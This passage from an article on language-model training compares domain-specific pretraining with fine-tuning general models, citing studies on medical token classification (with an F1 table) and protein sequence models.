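Fine-tuning a general model avoids the problem. In the same study, they trained a model on general text without the special domains, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each domain, mixing in some general text. The copies did about as well as models trained on the domain from the start. Michaud and colleagues similarly found that a small Python model needs much less data if it begins as a pruned general model.

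Rathi and Radford seem to report the opposite, that small, specialized models beat a large general one. They compared models as the basis for their classifier of medical tokens by training only a simple probe on each and measuring F1 on web pages.

| Model | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, a general model | 395 million | 0.812 |
| Small model trained on educational web pages | 65 million | 0.834 |
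| Pair of models reading in opposite directions, same text | 122 million | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half the text from medical papers | 122 million | 0.877 |

The small models won, but medical specialization contributed little. The biggest gain came from changing the design. Replacing half of the educational text with medical papers slightly lowered the score, though it slightly raised the score on a second test set made up mostly of academic papers. Labeling tokens is also a much narrower job than answering questions. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare a language model trained only on medical text with a general model fine-tuned on the same text, at equal total compute.

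Protein models are the clearest case where training on one domain works. English prose presumably teaches a model little about which amino acids fit together, and Maiwald and colleagues had plenty of public protein sequences to train on. Their models never had general abilities, so the narrow training did not reduce them.
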